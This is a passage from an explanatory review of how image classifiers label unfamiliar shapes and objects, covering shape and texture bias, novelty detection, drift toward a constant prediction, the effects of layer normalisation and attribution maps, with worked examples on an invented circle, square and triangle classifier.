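The 2018 study by Baker and colleagues included a similar test, with less clear results. VGG-19's first choice matched the shape for 5 of 40 pictures, the texture for 4, and neither for the other 31. For example, it labelled an aeroplane silhouette filled with otter fur as a hatchet. In another test, the researchers cut up six silhouettes and rearranged the parts. The network's top five labels still included the right one for five of the six silhouettes, while people given one second to look recognised only 23%.

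More recent work has largely moved away from the idea that these networks simply prefer texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out that the repainted pictures give texture an advantage because it covers the background as well as the object. They instead damaged one kind of information at a time, either by smoothing away fine texture or by cutting the picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained after each change.

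| | Texture smoothed | 3 × 3 pieces shuffled | 6 × 6 pieces shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| CLIP | 95% | 96% | 76% |

Shuffling small pieces breaks the short contours that large pieces mostly keep intact. Burgert and colleagues therefore conclude that the older networks depend mainly on local shape, which fits the results with circles and squares. But shuffling also adds false edges and breaks up coarse textures, so lost contours may not explain the whole drop to 28%. Some newer training methods also cut or blank out parts of pictures, which could have prepared those networks for shuffling.

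Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise how the earlier test counts labels. A network that is right about the shape 8% of the time and about the texture 2% of the time gets the same shape bias as one with 80% and 20%. The test also considers only a few classes. If a network's top three labels are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog", and "rabbit" isn't one of those classes, the test counts the answer as "cat". With all 1,000 labels available, convolutional networks named the shape in only 4% of the repainted pictures and the texture in 21%. Most of their labels therefore matched neither, and these are the labels that matter for objects from classes the networks weren't trained on.

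Kim and colleagues built a new test from separate pictures of clear shapes and clear textures. On this test, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, almost exactly balanced between shape and texture, compared with 0.77 on the old test. Neither score is a fixed property of the network, because the result depends partly on how easy the chosen shapes and textures are to recognize.

Networks also differ in how well they use the arrangement of parts. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) generated pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces, arranged, for example, as a wolf in one picture and an elephant in the other. A network gets credit for a pair only if it labels both pictures correctly, which guessing would achieve less than 2% of the time. Across 86 networks, scores ranged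 from almost zero to near the human level. Two networks with similar designs and about 75% accuracy on ImageNet scored 24% and 78%. The higher-scoring one was SigLIP, which, like CLIP, learned from captioned images. Training on repainted pictures raised shape bias but barely changed scores on this test.

Different networks may therefore label an unfamiliar shape by different properties. The label from AlexNet or an older ResNet-50 probably depends more on the shape's curves and corners than on its overall form. A model such as SigLIP may label the same drawing by its overall form, but this is a guess because the anagrams show only known objects.

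### Outlines optimised to get a chosen label

A classifier can confidently label an outline alone, at least when a program designs the outline for that purpose. Wang, Yong and colleagues searched for a single closed outline that an ImageNet network would assign to a chosen class (*Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks*, 2025). The picture contained only this shape, filled in on a black background.

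They described the outline as the path of a pen that returns to its starting point:

F(t) = sum of c_k × e^(ikt), for k from −K to K

F(t) is the pen's position at time t, as t runs from 0 to 2π, written as a complex number whose two parts are the horizontal and vertical coordinates. The k = 0 term sets the position of the whole shape. Every other term moves the pen around a circle |k| times. The sign of k sets the direction, and the coefficient c_k sets the circle's size and the starting point. The k = 1 term alone draws a circle, and adding the k = −1 term turns it into an ellipse. Terms with larger |k| add finer detail. K is the highest frequency allowed, so the sum has 2K + 1 terms. When K = 25, the whole outline takes 102 real numbers to describe, compared with about 50,000 pixels in the picture.

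This description also provides a measure of resemblance that doesn't come from a classifier. When a regular polygon is drawn at constant speed, the largest term that departs from a circle is 1/25 the size of the main term for a hexagon, 1/9 for a square and 1/4 for a triangle. By this measure, the hexagon is the closest of the three to a circle. A network may weigh the terms differently, though. *Differential sensitivity of humans and deep networks to the amplitude and phase* (Baker, Wilder and Elder, 2024) reports that people are much more sensitive than ImageNet networks to the low frequencies, which carry the overall form.

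Wang and colleagues searched for an outline for each class by repeatedly adjusting the coefficients to raise that class's probability. A penalty kept the shapes fairly smooth by keeping the low frequencies dominant. For "tench", a fish, the outline with K = 10 looked like a fish, and ResNet-50's next most probable classes included other fish. For "ice bear" (the polar bear), the probability rose from 1.14% at K = 5 to 98.86% at K = 25. Wang and colleagues ran the search for all 1,000 classes on seven networks. Once K exceeded 20, the target class ranked first for more than 96% of classes on most networks, and for about 90% on the Swin transformer.

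So colour, surface texture and background are not necessary for a confident label. The search found a suitable outline for almost every class, but it doesn't show that ordinary shapes often get those labels. A network could label every hexagon, star and heart "envelope" and still label some elaborate outline "ice bear". Confidence may rise with K because the extra terms make a shape look more like a bear overall, or because they just add small curves that the network associates with bears. Drawing random outlines with the same K and recording all their labels would better show how a network labels an ordinary new shape.

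### Shapes pasted over other objects

Wang and colleagues also pasted white shapes over people in photographs and measured how confidently a detector called YOLOv3 still found the person. In one comparison, a rectangle, an ellipse, a triangle and a star, which are closer to what an experimenter would normally paste in, had almost no effect, leaving its confidence between 93.2% and 94.9%. An optimised outline of similar area lowered it to 15.9%. A pasted shape can therefore change the result for another object in the picture, and the amount of that object it covers doesn't fully explain the effect. The test tracked only the "person" score, so we don't know what label the shapes themselves would have received.

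Which part of an image a shape covers can matter more than how much it covers. In a separate test on ResNet-50, Wang and colleagues searched for the part of a picture whose removal would change the label. Hiding a boxer dog's face, about 11% of the image, changed the label to "basenji", another breed. Any shape pasted over the face would have the same effect, so getting "basenji" after pasting a hexagon there would not show that the hexagon's shape caused the change.

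### Matching a new shape to stored examples

An ordinary classifier has to learn from its training pictures that a rotated or shrunken square is still a square. Dziadzio, Yıldız and colleagues tried handling these changes separately in *Infinite dSprites for Disentangled Continual Learning* (2023). Their program invents shapes by moving the corners of a regular polygon at random and joining them with straight or curved lines. It treats each shape as its own class and draws it in every combination of several sizes, angles and positions.

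The network estimates how far the shape has been moved, turned and resized, but doesn't label it. The system then undoes these changes, compares the result pixel by pixel with one stored picture of each class, and returns the label of the closest. Pixel distance is more useful here than it was for photographs because the system lines the shapes up first.

Dziadzio and colleagues trained a system on 2,000 shapes, then added one stored picture of each of 1,000 new shapes without retraining it. The system identified 95% of test images of the new shapes when it had to choose among those alone, and 93% when it could also choose the 2,000 old ones. Its ability to undo rotation and resizing carried over to shapes it was not trained on. The new shapes are no longer fully unseen classes, since the stored picture gives each one a label.

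If the system has no stored picture of a new shape, it gives the shape the label of the most similar one it has stored. It is designed to choose labels by resemblance, but whether an ordinary network does the same has to be tested. The method is far from ready for photographs, because it learned from drawings whose exact size, angle and position were known, and real objects also bend, turn in depth and cast shadows.

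Dziadzio and colleagues also used the distances to flag new shapes. If d₁ and d₂ are the squared distances to the closest and second-closest stored pictures, the system calls a shape new when

d₁ > σ × d₂

where σ is a threshold that the user sets. With σ = 0.5, a shape with distances of 2 and 10 counts as familiar, and one with 6 and 8 counts as new. The area under the precision-recall curve, which takes both missed new shapes and false alarms into account and equals 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.92. But a shape with distances of 40 and 100 would also count as familiar, even though it is far from both stored pictures, because the rule, like softmax, only compares the candidates with each other.

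## What inside the network ties a new object to an old label?

A classifier labels a wild plant "plant pot" when the plant-pot logit is higher than all the others. This may happen because of a partial match, in which the plant activates some of the features that real plant pots activate. If a picture is so unusual that it activates hardly any features, constants learned during training may decide the label instead. Researchers have looked for both effects by recording what networks compute on unfamiliar pictures.

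### Partial matches in a vision transformer

A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches, passes information between them over many layers, and collects a summary of the whole picture in a list of numbers called the class token. *Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) studies one such model, ViT-B/16, which computes its 1,000 ImageNet logits from a class token of 768 numbers. A single number in a class token may respond to several unrelated patterns, which makes the token hard to interpret.

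They therefore trained a small second network, a Top-k sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the class token. It turns the 768 numbers into 7,680 candidate features, keeps the 128 with the highest values and sets the rest to zero. From those 128 alone, it then tries to rebuild the original numbers. In outline:

h = the k largest entries of (A x + a), with every other entry set to zero

x̂ = B h + b

Here x is the class token, x̂ is the reconstruction, and k is 128. Training on ImageNet pictures, without their class labels, adjusts A, B, a and b to make the squared difference between x and x̂ small. With so few features for each picture, the autoencoder does best if each feature stands for a pattern that recurs across many pictures.

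The core features of a class are those with the highest average activation in its training pictures. To compare classes, Oh and colleagues took the top 5% for each class, or 384 features. For each pair of classes, they divided the number of these features that both have by the number that at least one has. The result was close to zero for most pairs and slightly higher for related classes, such as breeds of cat. They also compared the classes' full average activations, using a measure that is 1 for identical patterns and near 0 for unrelated ones. Eskimo dogs and Siberian huskies scored 0.94, while Shih-Tzus and passenger cars scored 0.03.

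Oh and colleagues then took outside photographs from iNaturalist, a collection of images of living species, that the transformer had labelled "plant pot". These photographs clearly activated the core features of "plant pot" but hardly activated those of "rosehip". On average over all classes, unseen objects activated the core features of their assigned label more weakly than real members of the class did, and those of other classes very little. This pattern held for several outside test sets, including the one that Bitterwolf and colleagues had checked by hand.

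This result follows partly from how the network works, because the plant-pot logit depends directly on the class token. Any picture labelled "plant pot" must therefore have a class token that scores highly with the plant-pot weights. However, features that real plant-pot photographs rarely activate could have added up to the same score. On average, the network seems to have labelled the unseen objects using much the same features as it uses for real members of the class.

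Oh and colleagues did not examine which visual pattern each of those features represents. Photographs of plant pots usually have plants in them, so the features they share with a wild plant may respond to leaves rather than pots, much as faces led AlexNet to the label "seat belt".

The evidence is also correlational, because the features were recorded but not changed. In the invented network, setting the hexagon's curvature to zero lowers its circle logit from 1.6 to −1.2 and raises its square logit from 1.0 to 2.4, so the label changes to "square". Setting its elongation to zero leaves the label at "circle", so the label depends on curvature but not on elongation. For the plants, a similar test would switch off the plant-pot core features and compare the effect with that of switching off other equally active features. Removing the leaves from the photographs and measuring both the core features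 and the label again would also reveal what activates the features.

The unseen pictures differed from real members in the shape of their activations as well as in their strength. Real members concentrate their activity in the few strongest core features of their class. In the unseen pictures, the activity was spread more evenly. Oh and colleagues measured this by dividing each core activation by the total, which gives a set of shares Pᵢ, and comparing these with the class's average shares Qᵢ:

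score = sum of Pᵢ × log(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

The score is zero when the shares match exactly. It had an average AUROC of 0.87 when used to detect unfamiliar pictures. Since the score ignores the total, the unfamiliar pictures can't just be fainter versions of the known ones.

### Novelty as missing features

The weaker core features fit an earlier proposal. Sagar Vaze and colleagues had found that a classifier's highest logit tends to be lower for unseen classes, and that a simple threshold on this logit detects those classes about as well as more elaborate methods. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, propose that the logit falls mainly because familiar features are missing, and much less because the network detects something new.

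In the invented network, a perfect circle with no corners, no elongation and a curvature of 1 has a circle logit of 4, while the hexagon's is 1.6. Half of the 2.4 difference comes from the hexagon's lower curvature (0.3 × 4) and half from its corners (0.6 × 2). The familiarity hypothesis predicts that in real networks most of the difference comes from missing features, like the curvature the hexagon lacks.

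Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six CIFAR-10 classes and showed it images from all ten. On average, images from the known classes had about 10 features with an activation above 1, while images from the unseen classes had about 6. The gap disappeared only at the lowest activation thresholds. On a two-dimensional map of the features, the known classes formed six separate clusters, and most unseen images lay in the middle. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) describes a similar pattern in digits, where training separates the seen classes but leaves the unseen digits 5 to 9 entangled.

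These counts don't show whether the missing features belong to the object or to its background. To investigate this, Dietterich and Guyer used PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs in which annotators have outlined the objects. They trained a classifier on eight classes, including dogs, boats and trains, with extra pictures from ImageNet. They held out seven others, including cats, cars and sofas. They then copied the photographs and heavily blurred the object in each copy, leaving the background sharp. If a feature's activation changes between the two versions, it must depend at least partly on the object. A feature whose activation stays the same may still depend on the object, because the blurring leaves the object's boundary visible.

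For each feature and class, they calculated an on-object score:

on-object score = average over images of the class of (activation in the original − activation in the blurred copy)

A feature with a score above 0.02 is a presence feature, which is more active when the object is visible. A feature with a score below −0.02 is an absence feature, which is more active when the blurring has removed the object. Features in between are neutral. There are four types of non-neutral feature, since a class can give a presence or absence feature either a positive or a negative weight.

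A feature's contribution to a logit is its activation times its weight. For an unseen image, Dietterich and Guyer took the class with the highest logit and measured how far each feature's contribution fell below its average in real members of that class. They then added up these drops for each type. The last column of the table gives the results for image 838, which had the lowest top logit of all 857 unseen images.

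| Feature type | Activation when the object is blurred | Weight for the class | Effect of blurring on the logit | Drop in the logit of image 838 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive presence | Falls | Positive | Lowers it | 6.232 |
| Negative absence | Rises | Negative | Lowers it | 1.114 |
| Positive absence | Rises | Positive | Raises it | 0.050 |
| Negative presence | Falls | Negative | Raises it | 0.130 |

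As the hypothesis predicts, most of the combined drop of 7.5 (about 83%) comes from positive presence features, which real members of the class normally activate and which count in its favour.

Image 838 is an extreme case, however, chosen for its low logit. Across all 857 images, the positive presence features still explained nearly all the variation in the top logit, but the unseen images with the highest logits activated these features more than the average real member did. A classifier can therefore give an unseen object a high score because it has many familiar features. Such cases were common enough that the top logit separated known from unseen classes with an AUROC of only 0.67.

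The four types also leave out neutral features. A feature for wheels would probably be neutral for dogs, because blurring a dog doesn't change the wheels in the picture. But a wheel on an unseen car could still lower the dog logit, and the sums for image 838 would miss this effect. The close link between the presence features and the top logit suggests that such effects were small in this experiment, but it doesn't rule them out.

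In the familiarity hypothesis, missing features explain why a new object's highest logit is low. The features that still match determine which class has that logit. Both explanations are compatible with Yang and colleagues' finding that nearest-category accuracy is higher in learned features than in pixels.

### How the familiarity hypothesis has held up

Dietterich and Guyer tested three predictions. They expected that hiding a known object would make it look new, and blurring the known objects lowered the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.54. They also expected that training on more classes would produce more informative features. For ten known and ten unseen CIFAR-100 classes, adding the other 80 classes to the training set raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.89, even though the score used only the logits of the ten known classes. Unseen images still activated fewer features than known ones after the additional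 training.

The remaining prediction was that the top logit would detect novelty better than the Mahalanobis distance. This distance measures how far a picture's features lie from the nearest class average, allowing for how much each feature normally varies. It uses the same scaling for every class, whereas a logit gives weight to the features that matter for its own class. The top logit did better on all five sets of classes tested. On Vaze and colleagues' hard set of unseen ImageNet classes, a ResNet-34 scored 0.73 with the top logit and 0.52 with the distance.

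The vision transformer that Oh and colleagues tested gave the opposite result. On a hard set from the same source, the top logit scored 0.64 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.72. Their averages over five outside sets were 0.77 and 0.87, respectively. With a transformer fitted to CIFAR-100, the top logit was slightly ahead again, at 0.86 against 0.85. The opposite result is stronger evidence against the prediction than against the hypothesis, since missing features could still lower the top logit even where another measure works better. But it suggests that some networks' features carry information about unseen objects that the top logit doesn't reflect.

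Xu, Keuper and Kao (2024) later supported this in *Know Yourself Better* with an experiment on coloured shapes. They trained one network on blue circles and red rectangles, which colour alone can separate. They trained another on the same two classes plus red circles, so that it also needed shape. They then showed both networks blue rectangles, a combination neither had seen. All three detection methods they tried worked better on the network trained on three classes.

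To check that this network had learned more about shape, Xu and colleagues froze the early part of each network and retrained the rest on unfilled outlines, which gave no colour cues. With only the first layers frozen, accuracy was 83% for the network trained on three classes and 73% for the one trained on two. An object's lack of a shape feature can lower a logit only if the network learned that feature in training. The features a network has learned also affect which label it assigns. A network that relied entirely on colour would label a blue rectangle "blue circle", because both shapes would activate the same features.

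The network with three classes also had more training pictures, so feature variety wasn't the only difference. The same problem affects a further test on CIFAR-100, in which Xu and colleagues trained on one to four groups of 20 classes and tested on a fifth. Detection improved as they added groups. The hypothesis also fits *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024). For networks trained on digits, that paper attributes the difference between detecting noise and detecting handwritten characters to the characters' familiar content.

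Dietterich and Guyer point out that a detector that relies on familiar features misses an unseen object when a known object elsewhere in the picture keeps the top logit high. They also predicted that someone could easily hide a new object by amplifying familiar features. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues, 2023) confirmed that small, deliberate changes to the pixels readily raise the top logit.

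Dietterich and Guyer doubt that current methods can avoid these weaknesses, because training doesn't reward a classifier for learning features that are useful only for unseen classes. They compare this with a 1970 experiment in which kittens that had seen only vertical or only horizontal lines became almost blind to lines in the other direction.

### Drift towards a constant guess

If a picture activates very few familiar features, little remains to determine the label. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that predictions for increasingly unfamiliar inputs tend to move towards a single fixed answer. This is the best guess that a network could make without seeing the input at all:

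best constant guess = the output f that minimises the average of loss(f, yᵢ) over all training labels yᵢ

If a classifier trained in the usual way had to give the same guess for every picture, its best guess would match each class's share of the training data. If 40% of the training shapes are squares, 30% are circles and 30% are triangles, the best guess is 40% "square", 30% "circle" and 30% "triangle".

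The experiments covered eight datasets, mostly of images, and included convolutional networks and a transformer for text. Some test sets showed ImageNet objects as sketches or artworks, while others contained CIFAR-10 images with added noise and blur. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, Kang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell its pictures from the training pictures. The classifier's average score would be 0.5 if it couldn't tell them apart and 1 if it could do so perfectly. For networks that classify, the researchers used the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match, to measure how far predictions were from the constant guess. In general, the easier it was to tell a test set from the training set, the closer the predictions came to the constant guess.

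These experiments used known classes with a changed appearance. The closest they came to unseen classes was testing new subtypes of known ones, so they give only indirect evidence of what happens to an object from an entirely new class.

Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the way signals pass through the layers. Each layer adds constants, called biases, to its weighted sums:

output of a layer = ReLU(weights × features + biases)

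In the later layers, the product of weights and features became smaller as the inputs became less familiar. A trained network's weights respond strongly to only a limited range of feature combinations. Features from training pictures mostly fall within that range, but features from unfamiliar pictures increasingly fall outside it, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases mostly determine the output. The researchers calculated the network's output with the signal at a late layer set to zero, and the biases alone gave something close to the best constant guess.

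They also proved a version of this for simplified ReLU networks with two classes. If a network is deep and wide enough, its final output stays large only if the features in each layer lie near one direction. The network's bias depends on the labels of the training examples closest to the boundary between the classes. It therefore matches the best constant guess only if those examples have the same mix of labels as the whole training set, which the proof doesn't guarantee.

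Suppose the invented network adds a constant of 0.3 to the square logit, which gives a blank picture a 40% probability of "square" and 30% for each of the other two labels. The original hexagon still gets the label "circle", at 52%. But if all its features shrink to a tenth of their size, its circle logit is 0.16 and its square logit is 0.40, so the label changes to "square", at 41%. This label depends more on how common squares were in training than on the hexagon.

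ImageNet's classes are roughly equal in size, so the best single prediction to make for every picture would give each class about the same probability. Even weak features could then decide the label. This might be one reason why the rangoli pictures that Ponde and colleagues tested received such scattered labels, but strong features that vary between pictures could also produce that scatter.

Kang and colleagues also report exceptions. Adversarial images of digits made the features larger throughout the network and moved the predictions away from the constant guess. Impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values, had the same effect on a network that estimates age from faces, although blurring the faces had produced the expected drift toward the constant guess. The network predicted higher ages as the noise increased. The researchers suggest that it may have treated the uneven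 texture as wrinkles, in which case the noise strengthened a familiar feature instead of destroying it.

### Growing confidence far from the data

This drift seems to contradict the proof by Hein and colleagues that a ReLU network's confidence can approach 100% as an input moves away from the training data. To test the effect, they multiplied the pixel values of random-noise images until a network was 99.9% confident in some label. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for house numbers.

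Most of these inputs were no longer valid images, because their pixel values were above the maximum. But when Hein and colleagues clipped the values to the permitted range, every ordinarily trained network still assigned more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the images. Scaling can therefore produce valid images that get confident but meaningless labels.

Hein and colleagues also measured confidence on pictures they had not scaled up in this way. The table gives the average probability of the assigned label, which can be no lower than 1% for CIFAR-100 and 10% for the others.

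| Training set | Test images of known classes | Images of other classes | Smoothed random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99.1% | 82.1% (handwritten letters) | 46.3% |
| House numbers | 98.0% | 73.2% (CIFAR-10) | 72.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 76.4% (CIFAR-100) | 82.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 56.0% (CIFAR-10) | 61.4% |

All four networks were less confident about unfamiliar pictures than about known classes, which fits the drift. But their confidence stayed far above the lowest possible value, so the drift was nowhere near complete. It also wasn't always greater for stranger pictures, since the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks were more confident about noise than about photographs of unfamiliar classes.

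Networks also seem to be confident on noise and on unseen objects for different reasons. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give every class the same probability on noise. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, this reduced average confidence on noise from 82.5% to 10%, but average confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs was still 76.4%. These photographs probably contain features that the network needs to recognize the known classes.

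The two findings about distant inputs conflict less than they seem to, because they involve different ways of moving away from the training data. Multiplying all the pixel values keeps the pattern the same and eventually widens the differences between the logits, as when the hexagon's features tripled. Rotating, blurring or redrawing a picture changes the pattern and usually shrinks the features. The exceptions that Kang and colleagues found fit this explanation, because the features grew in both cases.

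### What normalisation changes

Layer normalisation, a standard part of many transformers, limits the growth. It subtracts the average from a layer's values and divides the results by their standard deviation:

normalised value = (value − average of the layer) / standard deviation of the layer

Normalisation turns the hexagon's features of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.1 into about 0.51, 0.89 and −1.40. If the features triple, the normalised values stay the same, so a bolder drawing no longer raises the classifier's confidence.

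Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved more generally that for a broad group of networks without layer normalisation, including ReLU networks, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit on distant inputs. A single layer normalisation anywhere in the network keeps the output within a finite bound for every training set and every input. In their experiments with simple curves, ordinary networks continued the trend at the edge of the training data, while the outputs of normalised networks soon levelled off.

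The proof applies to the average output, over random starting weights, of infinitely wide, fully connected networks trained with squared error. Real image classifiers differ on each of these points. The guarantee also depends on how training proceeds. Ziomek and colleagues show that a normalised network can have weights that fit the training data perfectly and still produce unbounded outputs elsewhere.

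Layer normalisation prevents one route to extreme confidence, but it does not make a network uncertain about unfamiliar objects, because bounded outputs can still give high confidence. Even with 1,000 classes, a logit 10 higher than all the others gives a probability above 95%.

Layer normalisation doesn't explain the drift towards a constant either. Kang and colleagues found similar drift in networks with layer normalisation, with batch normalisation (which rescales features using statistics from many images) and with no normalisation. Layer normalisation scales weak features back up, but the next layer's weights may still respond poorly to that combination of features, so the signal can fade again.

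Ziomek and colleagues suggest that the number of values in each input matters. When this number is very large, most pairs of training inputs point in nearly unrelated directions, which makes the conditions for runaway growth in their proof very unlikely. An ordinary ReLU network may then behave almost like a constant over a wide range of moderately sized inputs. Photographs have many thousands of pixel values, but they also share features such as smooth surfaces and bright skies, so it is uncertain how well this argument applies to them.

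In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that both findings are correct in their own settings. They claim unbounded growth only for networks that predict a number without normalisation. They expect a constant instead where inputs have many values, where normalisation limits the features, or where softmax limits the output. This division is too simple for classifiers, because softmax keeps each probability below 100% but doesn't limit the logits. A classifier's confidence can therefore still grow, as in the proof by Hein and colleagues.

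For an ordinary picture of an unseen object, the size and direction of the features are therefore better guides than the distance from the training data. Partial matching could be separated from drift by training two networks on circles, squares and triangles, one with equal numbers of each and the other with twice as many squares, then testing both on increasingly blurred hexagons. If partial matches determine the labels of the clear hexagons, both networks should give most of them the same labels. If drift becomes the main influence as the blur increases, the network trained on more squares should label more hexagons "square", while the balanced network should become less confident without favouring any one label.

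## How do attribution maps show what the assigned label rests on?

An attribution map, or saliency map, colours a picture by how much each part raised or lowered the score of one chosen class. When a classifier labels a dog "dog", people often judge the map by whether it marks the dog. A hexagon labelled "circle" has no correct label available, so the map can only show which parts of the picture raised the circle logit and which lowered it.

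An attribution map that marks the whole hexagon is weak evidence of why the classifier chose its label. *Classifier-agnostic saliency map extraction* (2018) describes a system that learned to mark the important object in an image without knowing its class. The researchers tested the system on ImageNet classes they had left out of training. As long as at least half of the images stayed in training, it located objects from the unseen classes about as well as objects from familiar ones. A program can therefore find an object without knowing why a classifier labels it as it does.

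### Gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest maps use the gradient, which is the rate at which the class score changes as a pixel gets brighter. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes an early example. For the hexagon, a gradient map for "circle" marks the pixels where a tiny change would alter the circle logit most.

Multiplying each gradient by the value of its input gives a rough estimate of how much that input contributed. In the invented network, the estimate is exact because the gradients of a logit are its weights. The hexagon's circle logit of 1.6 splits into −1.2 from corners, 2.8 from curvature and 0 from elongation.

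In real networks, scores can flatten out as an input increases. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a score that rises from 0 to 1 as an input x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map attributes none of the score to x, even though x produced all of it.

Their solution, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline picture x′ and changes it gradually into the real picture x, adding up the gradients along the way:

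IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫ ∂s(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα, for α from 0 to 1

Here s is the score of the chosen class and xᵢ is one pixel value. In practice, a program averages the gradient at 20 to 300 points between the two pictures. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average gradient of 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives x an attribution of 1, the full score.

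The attributions always add up to s(x) − s(x′), a property called completeness. Integrated gradients therefore explain why the picture's score differs from the baseline's, and a different baseline can give different attributions. Sarpong and Commey (2026) illustrate this in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* with a score that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. Each input gets half the credit with a baseline of (0, 0), but the second gets all of it with a baseline of (1, 0), because only the second input differs from that baseline.

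For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black picture as the baseline. This is a poor choice for a black hexagon on white paper. The hexagon's pixels equal the baseline, so xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for them and all the credit goes to the white paper around them. Sarpong and Commey discuss other options, including a blurred copy of the picture and an average over many training pictures.

The blank drawing from the controlled experiment is a natural baseline for hexagons, but a map made with it leaves out the network's default preference. In the earlier example, adding a constant of 0.8 to the square logit changed the hexagon's label to "square". Integrated gradients from the blank drawing would still favour "circle", because the constant affects the blank drawing and the hexagon equally. To explain the label, the analyst has to report the blank drawing's logits with the maps.

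### Occlusion and Shapley values

In occlusion, a program covers one region of the picture, runs the network again and records how much the class score drops. This doesn't require access to the network's internals, but the covered region has to be filled with something. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) mentions average pixel values, blurred regions, random noise and content from a generative model.

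The patch used to cover part of an image can also affect the score. A grey square placed over one corner of a hexagon hides that corner but adds new ones. Sundararajan and colleagues object more generally that a score may drop simply because the network never saw anything like the altered picture in training.

Covering one region at a time can also miss evidence that appears twice. Suppose the circle logit is 1 if at least one of two arcs is visible and 0 if neither is. Covering either arc alone changes nothing, so occlusion gives both of them zero. Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this by revealing the parts in every possible order and averaging how much each part adds when it appears:

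φᵢ = sum over S of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of parts, S is any set of parts without part i, and v(S) is the class score when only the parts in S are visible. The fraction is the probability that exactly the parts in S come before i in a random order. Each arc comes first in half of the orders and adds 1 to the class score in those orders, so each gets a Shapley value of 0.5.

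Shapley values and integrated gradients can still disagree. If the score is the smaller of two inputs, and the first rises from 0 to 1 while the second rises from 0 to 3, integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, but Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

An exact calculation requires the score for all 2ᵈ combinations of d parts, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 parts. Programs such as KernelSHAP therefore divide the picture into larger regions and test only a sample of the combinations. The resulting map can't separate the effects of features within the same region, such as a corner and a curve.

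### Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation

Grad-CAM marks the places where features that favour the chosen class are active. It usually works on the last convolutional layer, where each feature k has a coarse grid of activations Aₖ showing where in the picture the network found it. The method averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get a weight for that feature, then combines the grids:

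map = ReLU(sum over k of weightₖ × Aₖ)

The program then enlarges this coarse map to the size of the picture. The ReLU removes evidence against the class, so on a hexagon, the map for "circle" could mark the rounded-looking parts of the outline and leave the corners blank, even though the corners lower the circle logit by 1.2. *Grad-CAM* (2016) also describes a version that reverses the sign of the gradients. It marks regions whose removal would make the network more confident in the class, which for "circle" would probably be the corners.

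Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) splits the score along the network's own connections. It starts with the class score at the output and works backwards. Each unit j divides its relevance Rⱼ among the units that feed into it, in proportion to what each of them contributed:

Rᵢ = sum over j of [ xᵢwᵢⱼ / (sum over all inputs m of xₘwₘⱼ) ] × Rⱼ

Here xᵢ is the activation of unit i and wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to unit j. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. Several variants of the rule address problems such as very large results when the denominator is close to zero. Unlike gradients, LRP can produce different maps for two networks that give identical outputs for every picture, because their internal connections differ.

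Gradient times input, integrated gradients from zero, occlusion, Shapley values and LRP all split the circle logit among the invented network's three features in the same way, as −1.2, 2.8 and 0. They agree because the network's logits are weighted sums of the features. In a deep network, features interact and scores flatten out, so the methods can give different results because they measure different things.

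### Comparing the candidate labels

Each of these methods explains one score, but the label depends on which score is highest. An analyst should therefore make a map for each plausible label and another for the difference between the top two logits. This last map, called a contrastive attribution, shows why the top label scored higher than the runner-up. The table gives the results for the hexagon.

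| Score explained | Corners | Curvature | Elongation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | −1.2 | +2.8 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Square | +2.4 | −1.4 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Triangle | +1.8 | −2.1 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Circle minus square | −3.6 | +4.2 | 0 | 0.6 |

In the last row, the corners count 3.6 against "circle" and the curvature counts 4.2 for it, so the two nearly cancel and a slightly different hexagon could get the label "square". The label looks fairly secure in the circle row alone, which shows strong support from curvature and a small penalty for corners but leaves out the 2.4 that the corners add to the square logit.

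The margin between circle and square is always 6 × (curvature − corners), because the two classes' weights differ by 6 for each of these features. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) points out that a comparison of any two classes depends only on the last-layer weights of those two, so the triangle weights don't affect whether the hexagon scores higher for circle or for square.

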